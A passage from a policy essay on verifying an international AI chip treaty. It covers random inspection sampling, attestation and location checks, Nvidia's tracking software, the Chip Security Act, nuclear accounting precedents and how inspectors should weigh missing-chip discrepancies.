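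The state also does not have to wait for a full stock before using the chips. If it hid 100 H100s a month and put each batch to work at once at 40% utilization, it would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than five months and 10<sup>26</sup> in about three years and eight months. On average, the Page's test tuned to that rate of removal would raise an alarm some months after the state reached 10<sup>26</sup>.

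Under a treaty meant to last decades, a cheater loses fairly little by waiting. Taking 100 chips a month is too slow for a government that expects to need them within two years, but it would suit one that only wants the option of breaking out later. Such a government could stay below a significant quantity in every balance period for twenty years, and the IAEA's definition of protracted diversion doesn't cover that. A chip treaty should therefore apply its significant quantity to the total missing since the treaty began.

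## Random inspection and continuous monitoring of declared chips

The tests for gradual removals work only if inspectors can trust the count of chips. Testing every chip would take too long. A state with a million chips has 125,000 eight-chip servers, and a bench that tests 128 servers a day would need almost 1,000 days for all of them. Inspectors would therefore test a random sample and use seals, cameras and software to watch the rest between visits.

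### How many chips to check

Suppose a state has N declared chips and has secretly removed M of them. An inspector picks an identifier at random from the register and asks to see that chip. The chance of picking a missing chip is M/N, so the chance of picking one that is present is 1 − M/N. The chance that n independent checks all miss the diversion is (1 − M/N)<sup>n</sup>. For a detection probability of p, that has to equal 1 − p, which gives

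n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

If 10,000 chips are missing from a declared stock of one million, inspectors need about 230 random checks (ln(0.1) / ln(0.99)) to have a 90% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. If the same number are missing from a stock of 20 million, they need about 4,600.

| Chips missing | Checks needed, 1 million declared | Checks needed, 20 million declared |
|---|---|---|
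| 10,000 | 230 | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 46,000 |
| 80 | 28,800 | 576,000 |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a more complicated version of this formula for catching states that misuse declared chips. Each chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the model it was training, and inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips. Baker simplified the formula and applied it to chip accounts. Shavit also found that a cheater gains very little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then get more chances to pick each one. The same is true of diversion. Monthly samples are about as likely to include one of 5,000 chips missing for a year as one of 10,000 missing for six months.

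The IAEA's formula for yes-or-no checks looks different. If β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion and d is the number of missing items,

n = N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

The IAEA's formula starts with the chance that a sample of n items from a store of N leaves out any particular missing item, which is 1 − n/N. The chance of leaving out all d missing items is about (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. For 10,000 chips missing from a million, this formula also gives 230 checks. The two formulas give different results for small stores because Baker's allows an inspector to draw the same item twice. If a state has emptied four of 400 plutonium cans, Baker's formula gives 229 checks and the IAEA's gives 175.

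The IAEA calculates d by dividing the significant quantity by the amount of material in an average item. A chip treaty should do the same with computing power. A state that diverts chips rated at 2.3 H100-equivalents each needs only about 4,350 of them to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents, so inspectors would need about 530 checks instead of the 230 needed if it diverted 10,000 H100s. They could reduce that number by sampling the most powerful chips more heavily.

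### When a check misses a fake

These formulas treat every check as perfect. If a state has left dummies in place of the missing chips, an inspector may look straight at one and accept it. Let q be the chance that a check recognises a false chip. Each random check then exposes the diversion with probability qM/N, and the sample size becomes

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qM/N)

For 10,000 dummies among a million chips and a 90% detection probability:

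| Chance of recognising a dummy (q) | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 230 |
| 50% | 460 |
| 10% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 23,000 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

If every dummy carries a perfect copy of the right label, an inspector who only reads labels has a q of zero and could scan all one million items without finding a dummy. A timed benchmark on an isolated server has a q close to 100%, so 230 benchmarks are more likely to find a dummy than a million label scans.

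The table also overstates how well weak checks work, because its figures are calculated as if each dummy had an independent chance of fooling the inspector. A state would probably use one method for all of them. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that their test exposes the state's method, and so detects every dummy, and a 90% chance that it detects none. The average q is 10%, but the chance of catching the state can never exceed 10%, however many chips inspectors test. Using two very different tests would help much more than testing a larger sample.

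### Refusals, delays and borrowed chips

A sample is random only if the operator can't predict or influence it. If the inspectors drew the identifiers themselves, the host might suspect them of choosing the most sensitive racks. Each side could instead write down a secret number and reveal it at the same time as the other. A computer would use the sum to pick the chips, so neither side could control the result alone.

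An operator that can refuse inspection requests can use the refusals to hide missing chips. If 1% of the stock is missing, a random sample of 230 chips will include an average of 2.3 missing ones. An operator allowed to refuse 5% of requests because a server is busy or secret could refuse about 11, which is easily enough to avoid being asked to produce the missing chips. Inspectors should therefore count a chip as missing until the operator produces it, and seal the server in the meantime.

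Inspectors also have to spread their checks across sites. Suppose the million chips are in fifty data centers of 20,000 each, and the state takes all 10,000 from one of them. Inspectors who visit five randomly chosen sites have only a 10% chance of visiting the right one, however many chips they test at each. To get the formula's 90% chance of detection, they would have to draw the 230 chips from the whole country, which means traveling to all fifty sites to test four or five chips at each.

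Shavit suggests that operators could bring the selected chips to a neutral inspection site after removing sensitive parts such as storage drives. This would save travel and keep inspectors out of secret buildings. But it would also give operators time to fetch a missing chip, which would be easy if only two or three of the 230 were missing. Inspectors could prevent this by naming the selected chip only after reaching its rack, then sealing its server before the trip.

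Inspectors should also give little notice of a visit. Baker reports that countries that have signed the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors extra powers, must let them in with two hours' notice, down from 24. A truck averaging 80 km an hour can bring chips back from 1,900 km away in 24 hours, but from only 160 km away in two.

Random inspections are harder to evade than predictable ones. If inspectors come every 90 days, a state could remove 10,000 H100s the day after one visit and return them the day before the next. At 40% utilization, the chips would perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 88 days, more than it took to train GPT-4. If inspectors instead came at random times, once a month on average, the state would have only about a 5% chance of going that long without a visit.

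A state can also hide missing chips by moving spares to each site before inspectors arrive. If each of the fifty data centers is 200 chips short, the state needs only 200 spares when inspectors visit one site at a time, but 1,000 when they visit five at once and 10,000 when they visit all fifty at once. Checking each chip's identity would also expose chips that had been moved, but simultaneous visits help even where the identity check is weak.

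Finally, an operator might claim that it has just shipped the chip. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice of moves, so this would be a violation unless the register already showed the shipment. Baker's minimum holding period would keep each new batch in place long enough for inspectors to see it. If inspectors visit at random times, once a month on average, they have a 37% chance of arriving during a 14-day hold and a 63% chance during a 30-day hold.

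Inspectors should also check new arrivals at a higher rate. If 400 of the 2,000 chips recorded as arriving this month don't exist, 11 random checks among the new arrivals have a better than 90% chance of hitting at least one of the missing chips.

Baker compares the holding period to the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", in which a nuclear facility's operator regularly files records that it can't later change, and inspectors arrive with little warning to compare them with what they find. A chip operator could do this without revealing its register every day. It would send the inspectorate a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole register and a secret random number. During an inspection, it would show inspectors the register and the number so they could recompute the code and check that it matched. Changing one entry would change the code, so the operator couldn't invent a shipment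 after learning of an inspection.

### What inspections would cost

In Baker's most demanding case, inspectors examine 580,000 chips a year to detect 10,000 missing from 2.5 billion. He estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year during stocktakings and check another 25,000 seals, so the chip inspectorate would make about three and a half times as many checks. Baker argues that this would be affordable because a world with 2.5 billion AI chips would also have a much larger economy.

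Baker also estimates that production lost to nuclear inspections is about 0.002% of gross world product, and that chip inspections would raise the figure to 0.006%. The chip estimate assumes that testing one chip idles 100 others for a day and, very pessimistically, that AI chips produce the entire world's output. Baker calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, but his assumptions are cautious enough that lost computing time is unlikely to be the main objection to inspecting chips.

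Shavit considers a case with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

At the same rate, detecting 10,000 chips missing from 20 million with a fresh sample every month would take about 55 inspectors. If the significant quantity were 80 chips, a single yearly round would take 576 inspectors, and a state could finish its prohibited training run before they detected the diversion. Random inspection is therefore much better suited to a treaty meant to detect thousands of missing chips than to one meant to detect dozens.

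Travel could easily cost more than testing. Monthly visits to fifty data centers in one country would require 600 inspections a year. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections worldwide in each of 2019 and 2020.

### Seals, cameras and exits

Inspectors can make fewer visits if they have good evidence that nothing has moved since the last one. Seals work well for stored chips. Once inspectors have tested and sealed a crate of servers, they only need to check the seal on the next visit and retest the servers if it is broken.

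Seals on working servers would cause more trouble, because technicians have to open the servers for repairs. In the earlier example, operators returned 50,000 units a year from a fleet of a million chips. At that rate, technicians would open up to 137 sealed servers a day across the country, too many for an inspector to attend every repair. Technicians could instead apply a new numbered seal on camera, and inspectors could give recently opened servers a higher chance of random inspection.

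Inspectors could also monitor the exits of declared facilities, since a chip has to leave the building to reach a covert one. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles offers a good precedent. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked departing vehicles that were big enough to carry a banned missile. Chips are much harder to spot than missiles. A server is heavy enough to need a trolley, but a bare processor module fits in a backpack, so guards would have to scan bags as well as trucks.

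Baker would have inspectors guard the exits of rooms as well as the building during an inspection, so that staff couldn't move chips from a room that had been inspected to one that hadn't. Inspectors would also compare the building with its declared plans, because cameras on the known doors would miss chips carried out through a door hidden behind a false wall.

Cameras can fail by accident, so a state could disable one and claim it malfunctioned. The inspectorate should treat an hour without footage like a broken seal and test more of the chips in that area. Two cameras covering the same exit from different positions, with separate power supplies, would make these gaps rarer.

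### Asking chips where they are

Attestation can check the whole stock at once. If the inspectorate challenged every chip over the network each day, it would notice a missing response within hours. Some chips would not respond because they were switched off or under repair. If this were true of half a percent of a million chips, 5,000 would fail to respond each day, so inspectors would need to visit a sample of the unresponsive chips.

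A chip in a hidden building can also answer over a network, so inspectors would want to know where the answer came from. They can limit the possible distance by timing it. At 200 km per millisecond, the speed of light in optical fibre, a chip that replies t milliseconds after a trusted server's request is no more than

distance = 200 × t / 2

kilometres away. Several trusted servers in different places can narrow down the location further. A strict limit would use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of a radio signal, in case the operator has a faster link than fibre.

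Delays can make a chip seem farther from a server than it is, but not closer, because its signal can't travel faster than light. So a chip in China can't respond to a server in Malaysia, more than 1,000 km away, as quickly as a chip in Malaysia can. The main way to evade this check is to steal the missing chip's key and use it to respond from a device in Malaysia.

Locating a chip by signal round-trip time is not very precise, because chips and network equipment add delays. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of uncertainty in the round trip. That is enough to show that a chip hasn't left the country, which is what export controls require. A treaty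 inspectorate would have to detect much shorter moves, because the covert facility may be across the street from the declared one.

Inspectors could locate chips more precisely by putting their own timing device inside the declared building. Each microsecond of a round trip through fibre corresponds to at most 100 metres of distance. But a chip takes far longer than a microsecond to compute a signature, so chips would probably need a special circuit to reply quickly.

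Stolen keys are a reason to combine attestation with random physical checks. Shavit notes that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, but most such attacks leave physical damage. If a state opened thousands of chips to extract their keys and then returned the chips to their racks, inspectors could find the damage in a sample. If it kept those chips elsewhere, inspectors would find gaps or dummies in the racks.

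### Power meters and work records

A data center with 20,000 H100s at full load uses about 14 megawatts for the chips alone. If 2,000 are missing, its maximum power draw drops by 1.4 megawatts, which a meter should easily show. If 200 are missing, the drop is 140 kilowatts, or 1%, which could easily be hidden by ordinary changes in workload. But 140 kilowatts can power a useful amount of computing. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts, based on the 3,600 kWh a day given in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

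Inspectors could get a clearer power reading by asking the site to run every chip at full load for ten minutes. The state could use an electric heater to draw the power that missing chips would have used, so inspectors would also want every chip to return correct answers to a calculation. The state might then send some of the calculations to its hidden chips. A full-load test would force it to coordinate the heater and the rerouted calculations with no advance notice, but inspectors would still need to open some servers to check that the chips are there.

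Inspectors can also compare the number of chips a site declares with its usage records. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. If a site declares 20,000 chips but has never rented out more than 18,000 at once, inspectors should ask to see the other 2,000. A state-owned company could invent bills, but independent customers have their own records and would complain if they paid for servers that didn't exist. This check works much less well for a military data center with no outside customers.

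Baker and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on trusted chips to confirm that it was real. Inspectors would then check whether all the declared work added up to the site's expected capacity, estimated from power meters and other sensors. To hide the removal of a tenth of its chips, an operator would have to fabricate a tenth of its declared work. This method still has unsolved technical problems, including how to estimate the most work a given cluster could have done.

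They also suggest whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about the diversion and how loyal those people are.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Some of this monitoring already exists commercially. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software, later named Fleet Intelligence, that customers could use to monitor their GPUs. A program on each server sends data to Nvidia's cloud service, which displays an inventory of the customer's chips and checks their integrity by attestation. Cloud companies including Lambda and IREN tested an early version. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses signal delay to check whether chips are where they should be.

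On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, and that its staff would continue to visit customers' sites. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. If all of these were Blackwells, they would amount to less than 2% of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025.

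Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to companies that refuse. It also reports that the software's attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, which excludes the H100 even though it can sign challenges too.

The requirement would help in cases like Megaspeed's, where a list of the chips that responded would have been better evidence than a tour of some data centers. The list would still have been inconclusive, because chips in unopened boxes can't respond.

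### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of tracking for exported chips. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December 2026. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) describes this as the first sign of his support. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and the Act was not law.

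The Act wouldn't necessarily require signal timing. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. Accepting company statements alone would add little, since the buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly supplied many false ones.

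*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the Act that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version lists "periodic" audits as one option but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move evidence before the auditors arrived. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the example of the 90-day visits supports the criticism. However, the Commerce Department would choose among the options and could still insist on surprise visits. It would have up to a year after the Act became law to impose the requirement.

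Even a strict version would cover only part of what a treaty needs. The Act applies to chips in foreign countries, but most of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. A treaty partner would want the same checks on American data centers.

### Secrecy, back doors and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require its own software makes it hard to believe that tracking is infeasible, at least the looser kind that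 export controls need.

The burden on operators is a more reasonable complaint, although the software itself is free. Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Rudometkin complained that new American export rules were forcing honest customers through another round of time-consuming checks, but said his company would gladly adopt the tracking software if it helped those customers get approval. Operators under a treaty might likewise accept more monitoring in return for faster permission to move chips.

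Governments will worry more about secrecy. A daily record of how heavily each chip is used could reveal when a military laboratory starts a big project. An inspectorate that only needs to account for chips could collect identifiers, signatures and reply times instead of that record. Even a list of chip locations is sensitive, but Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

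The other fear is that a chip able to report its location could also be shut down remotely. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia says its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. It has published the code of the program that customers install, but they can't examine its cloud service or the chip's internal design in the same way.

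A treaty could avoid some of this problem by keeping the manufacturer out of the monitoring. The inspectorate could install a small device in each data center to send challenges to the chips and store their signed replies. Engineers from both sides would inspect the device before installation, and it would have no connection outside the data center. Inspectors would collect the replies in person, so they would learn of a missing chip only at their next visit.

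## When a discrepancy is evidence of cheating

Suppose a monthly balance comes out 400 chips short, meaning that the building holds 400 fewer chips than the register lists. That alone doesn't show that anyone has cheated. When cheating is rare, most alarms are false, even with a good test. Say that one balance in 100 involves a diversion, and that inspectors use the plutonium rule of 95% detection and 5% false alarms. Out of 10,000 balances, the test will flag 95 of the 100 with a diversion and 495 of the 9,900 without one, so only 16% of alarms are genuine.

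### From alarm to accusation

Inspectors can improve on that 16% before they accuse anyone by recounting the stock, asking the operator to explain the gap, and demanding wider access if the explanation fails. The table continues the example with invented success rates. The recount clears 90% of the honest balances, the explanation clears 80% of those that remain, and wider access clears 90% of the rest. The explanation and wider access steps also each wrongly clear a tenth of the cheats.

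| After this step | Dishonest balances still under suspicion | Honest balances still under suspicion | Share that are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Recount | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| Explanation | 86 | 10 | 90% |
| Wider access | 77 | 1 | 99% |

The burden of proof shifts as the case proceeds. At the recount, the inspectorate must show that the gap is real. In June 1980, an unusually large amount of weapons-grade material was unaccounted for at Rocky Flats, an American nuclear weapons plant. GAO's *Alleged Missing Nuclear Material From DOE's Rocky Flats Weapons Production Plant* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, says the investigation included a complete inventory and that the auditors found no evidence of anyone removing material. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA also often responds to ambiguous findings with a new inventory, although this is slow and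 expensive.

Once the recount confirms the gap, the operator has to explain it. The explanation should include something inspectors can check against other sources, because a detailed lie is often easy to disprove. Baker gives two examples from nuclear inspections. Syria said some suspicious material was for shielding hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. Iran said nothing had happened at one site during a certain period, but satellite images showed activity there.

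If the explanation fails, inspectors need more access than usual, and they must justify the request. The IAEA can ask for a "special inspection", but Baker found that in practice it does so only when it already has credible evidence of a violation. That is a poor rule, since inspectors usually want access to get that evidence. A chip treaty could make a discrepancy that is still unexplained after 30 days sufficient grounds for the request.

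A state that refuses access takes on the burden of proof again. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that the treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea, after samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the IAEA's governing board decided to report it to the UN Security Council.

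Under the IAEA's standard agreement, its board can report a state if inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so the board didn't have to prove that North Korea had diverted anything. A chip treaty could use the same wording for a first finding, which would put the burden of proof on the state. A finding that the state had deliberately diverted chips should require positive evidence, because it might lead to sanctions or worse.

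### Four nuclear shortfalls

Nuclear plants have had several gaps large enough to test this procedure. The figures for the three plutonium plants below come mainly from Lyman.

| Plant | Amount missing | Significant quantities | Time to resolve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUMEC, Pennsylvania | 94 kg of highly enriched uranium | more than 3 | Unresolved since 1965 | No charges |
| PFPF, Japan | about 69 kg of plutonium | nearly 9 | About two and a half years after it became public | Operator recovered most of it from equipment |
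| Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan | 206 kg of plutonium | nearly 26 | Built up over 25 years | Operator explained all but 59 kg |
| THORP, Britain | about 190 kg of plutonium | nearly 24 | About nine months | Operator found a leak |

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation processed uranium in the town of Apollo, and some of it went missing. Some investigators suspected that it had gone to Israel's weapons programme, but it could also have stuck in pipes or left with the waste. *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (McTiernan, Nelson and colleagues, 1978) cites a 1967 audit that couldn't establish when or how the losses had occurred, because the company's records were too poor.

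FAS's *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) reports that the auditors in a second review, in 1978, also couldn't say whether a diversion had happened, and that the CIA and FBI had refused them documents. Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and his colleague Roger Mattson had more information when they returned to the case in 2010. They concluded from circumstantial evidence that the uranium had ended up in Israel. Thomas (2017), in *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago*, suggests that the only way to find out may be to dig up an old waste dump.

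McTiernan and colleagues also describe a congressional hearing in July 1977 at which Lee Gossick, a senior NRC official, testified that the commission had no evidence that anyone had stolen a significant amount of nuclear material. Congressman Tsongas asked whether it had any evidence that nobody had. Gossick could only answer that accounts were just one safeguard and that physical security mattered too. The NRC's chairman later decided that "no conclusive evidence" was probably a better description of the NUMEC case, and that the commission had to design its safeguards as if a diversion could have occurred. That seems right, because a realistic possibility of theft is enough reason for a regulator to tighten the rules, even without the proof a prosecutor would need.

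Hold-up accumulated from year to year at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF), a fuel plant. The operator said the plutonium was powder stuck inside its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets used to handle it. Instruments could measure the powder in place only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so nobody could use the accounts to rule out that a bomb's worth had been taken. After the gap in the accounts became public in 1994, the operator spent about $100 million replacing old glove boxes. By late 1996 it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg, which could still have been more than one significant quantity.

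In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that the nearby Tokai reprocessing plant had a shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium, about 3% of all it had separated since 1977. Three months later Japan used calculations to attribute 106 kg to high-level waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the metal casings of the spent fuel. The decay is easy to check, but a cheat could inflate a figure like the one for waste. That left 59 kg unexplained, which is more than seven significant quantities. The IAEA still concluded in 2004 that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use. It was probably correct, but it must have relied on more than the plant's accounts.

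The leak at THORP showed up in the accounts months late, and theft of the solution would have produced the same figures. Staff learned that it was a leak by sending a camera into a sealed room and seeing the liquid on the floor.

Nobody could distinguish error from theft by accounting alone at any of the four plants. At PFPF and THORP, people settled the question by opening the equipment or looking inside the room. At NUMEC, nobody found the uranium or kept good enough records to trace it, and the dispute has lasted more than sixty years.

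### A missing chip is somewhere

Unlike nuclear material, chips can't go missing on paper because some is stuck in a pipe or an instrument reads 15% high. Once inspectors have recounted a site, they can be fairly sure that the missing chips really are absent, and they can use the identifiers to look for each one. If a site is 400 chips short, they might find 250 in other racks and 60 at repair shops, and trace another 40 to duplicate entries, which leaves 50 unexplained.

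Those 50 chips are easier to trace if inspectors have seen them before. If the only evidence of their arrival is the operator's entry, they may never have reached the site. An inspector who scanned them in March and finds them gone in June knows they were there, and only needs to investigate the people who had access during those three months.

The remaining explanations that would clear the state of cheating are clerical error, theft by outsiders and theft by corrupt staff. A technician who steals ten H100s could make up to $310,000 at 2025 prices, and has a strong motive to falsify the register. Inspectors who find the false entries could easily mistake them for the state's.

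### State, firm or thief

The records Baker proposes should be enough to establish who was responsible for guarding the missing chips, and he thinks they might also point to a particular international heist. They provide much less evidence of who ordered the removal, and Baker admits that he glosses over attribution except in one footnote.

The pattern of the losses may help distinguish cheating from theft. A gang might steal 500 chips from one truck, or a corrupt manager might take them from one building, but neither could easily take ten chips from each of fifty data centers every month. Losses spread that evenly across sites with different owners would point to someone with authority over all the sites, though faulty software could produce the same pattern in the register.

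The state's behaviour after the loss is also evidence. An honest government would normally report the theft quickly, let inspectors interview the guards and try to prosecute someone. But a government that diverted the chips itself could do all of this for show and blame a company that had followed its orders. Inspectors should therefore try to find out where the chips went, even if someone has been convicted.

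A treaty could avoid some of these arguments by continuing to count lost chips toward the host state's quota, whoever took them. The inspectorate would then need to establish intent only for a further accusation of cheating.

Even proof of intent may not be enough to bring a response. In *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, Gilinsky treats the NUMEC case as a theft by Israel that the United States chose not to react to. He compares this to people's reluctance to report a friend's crime, and warns that deterrence is unreliable unless a response is certain.

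### The server in Shanghai

If a missing chip is found, its serial number can settle part of the dispute within days. In November 2026 a Shanghai company pledged a rack of Nvidia servers as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found the rack's serial number in documents submitted to Chinese regulators. The number identified the rack as a GB300 system with 72 Blackwell chips, which may not be shipped to China without an American licence. Bloomberg then traced the number to the manufacturer through a public warranty database, according to *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026).

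The manufacturer was Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Three days after Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte said it had matched the equipment to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). It didn't name the customer and said it didn't know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. Gigabyte requires buyers to promise in writing not to divert servers, but TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out that such a promise doesn't show where a server goes after it ships.

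Financial records without serial numbers are much harder to interpret. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) describes filings, reviewed by Reuters, that list a large amount of equipment, much of it at the same Shanghai site. One entry covers 1,024 chips with a combined speed of "989 PFLOPs", or just under 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each. That fits both the H100 and the H800, a version of it that Nvidia could legally sell in China until late 2023. The filings don't show whether the chips were restricted or how they entered the country.

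The serial number appeared in a loan document, and a dishonest borrower could have copied it from a rack somewhere else, so an inspector would want to see the rack itself. If the rack is there, the match rules out a clerical error and identifies the Malaysian customer as the first party that has to explain how it got there. The match doesn't show whether that customer sold the rack, lost it to thieves or acted for someone else. The 72 chips are also a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands in the Megaspeed discrepancy, and Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

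Under a treaty, the meaning of such a find would depend on what the state had already told the inspectorate.

| Register entry for the chip | What its discovery elsewhere would show |
|---|---|
| In a declared rack | Someone moved it without reporting the move, and any object in the rack with its number is a fake |
| Stolen | The report was probably true if a dealer had the chip, and probably false if the state's own laboratory was using it |
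| Destroyed | The certificate was false, or the wrong chip went into the shredder |
| Never listed | The opening declaration or a factory's output report was incomplete |

A state has to commit to one of these entries before it knows which chips will turn up. That is a good reason to demand a specific explanation for every missing chip early on, even if inspectors can't check it at the time.

### What to do while the evidence is unclear

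Most missing chips will never turn up in a loan document, so an inspectorate also needs responses it can use without being certain of cheating. Baker and colleagues describe five, which run roughly from mildest to most severe. The first is to ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in earlier arms control treaties. The next is a focused investigation, in which inspectors test more chips and interview more people at the suspicious site. The inconvenience gives the operator a reason to keep better records.

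Inspectors could then ask for more intrusive access than the treaty normally allows. To protect secrets, they might begin by having the operator's staff check its declarations, and inspect the code themselves only as a last resort.

If the inspectorate suspected a diversion, it would make the most sense to freeze all chip shipments into and out of the suspicious sites, and to hold back new deliveries to the state until it had explained the discrepancy. In an emergency, the inspectorate could also demand that the state switch off some or all of its declared clusters, but that would only stop misuse of declared chips and wouldn't affect chips diverted elsewhere.

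Finally, the other states could impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability. This is meant to deter a state from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to punish. Suppose a state has ten incidents, and inspectors think each is 30% likely to be deliberate. The state would go unpunished if punishment required 90% confidence, but would receive the equivalent of three full penalties if each incident brought 30% of one. An unlucky honest state with ten incidents would be punished just as much, so partial penalties should be mild and reversible, such as a temporary cut in quota.

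Governments already act on suspicion in export control. According to AsiaOne, the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026 over the risk that it would divert chips, while the criminal investigation was still open. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The United States can do this because foreign companies have no right to buy American chips. Treaty members would probably insist on a hearing before being penalized.

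### People who would know

A state that diverts thousands of chips has to involve many people. Baker and colleagues list the engineers who use the hidden chips, the officials who order the operation, the staff who defeat the monitoring, and the workers who build and run the secret site. Suppliers and clerks in finance or procurement might also notice signs of the diversion. Any of them could tell an inspector whether a discrepancy was an accident.

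The state will try to stop employees from informing inspectors. Inspectors could protect an informant by meeting many employees in private for the same length of time, so that a long conversation doesn't give anyone away. They could pay rewards only for allegations they confirm, which would discourage false ones. If the state sent impostors in place of the real staff, one of them might report it.

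A state that wanted to extract keys from thousands of chips would need hardware security specialists, who are scarce. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Inspectors could probably identify many of the state's specialists and offer each a chance to talk.

Interviews can also expose a false story if people give inconsistent accounts of the same delivery. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for this, because governments could abuse them.

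Intelligence agencies may know more than any of these witnesses, but their evidence is harder for other countries to check. A rival could invent a tip, and a guilty state could dismiss a true one as disinformation. Inspectors should use a tip to decide which building to visit and base their finding on what they see there. At NUMEC the agencies withheld documents even from their own country's auditors, so inspectors can't count on their help.

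### Many disputes or a known leak

The number of cases that reach any of these steps depends on where the inspectorate sets the alarm threshold. Suppose a treaty covers 400 data centers that each close a balance every month, and that honest errors at each site have a standard deviation of 42 chips, as in the fifty-site example.

| Alarm threshold per site | False alarms a year | Chance that a loss of 100 chips sets off the alarm |
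|---|---|---|
| 42 chips | 762 | 92% |
| 84 chips | 109 | 65% |
| 126 chips | 6 | 27% |
| 168 chips | one in about seven years | 5% |

With the lowest threshold, inspectors would open about two disputes a day against honest operators. Governments would soon treat alarms as routine, and a cheating state could hide among the innocent ones. With the highest threshold, alarms would be rare and serious, but any state could work out that it could take 100 chips from a site in a given month with little risk of detection. Tests of running totals would catch repeated diversions, but a treaty with a significant quantity of 80 chips couldn't tolerate even one diversion of that size.

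The best compromise is probably a low threshold for asking questions and a much higher one for accusations. Checking a discrepancy is less disruptive at a data center than at a plutonium plant, where a second inventory may stop production for days. Inspectors can send the data center's operator a list of identifiers and ask for a rescan, so even 762 queries a year are manageable if most are resolved that way. An accusation would require chips that stayed missing for months, together with a false explanation, a refusal of access or a chip found somewhere else.

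Some small gaps will still be unexplained but won't justify an accusation. Inspectors could choose one in five of these at random for a full investigation. A state that removed 80 chips on ten occasions, and left each gap unexplained, would then have an 89% chance of facing at least one full investigation.

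## How much computing power could leak from declared stocks

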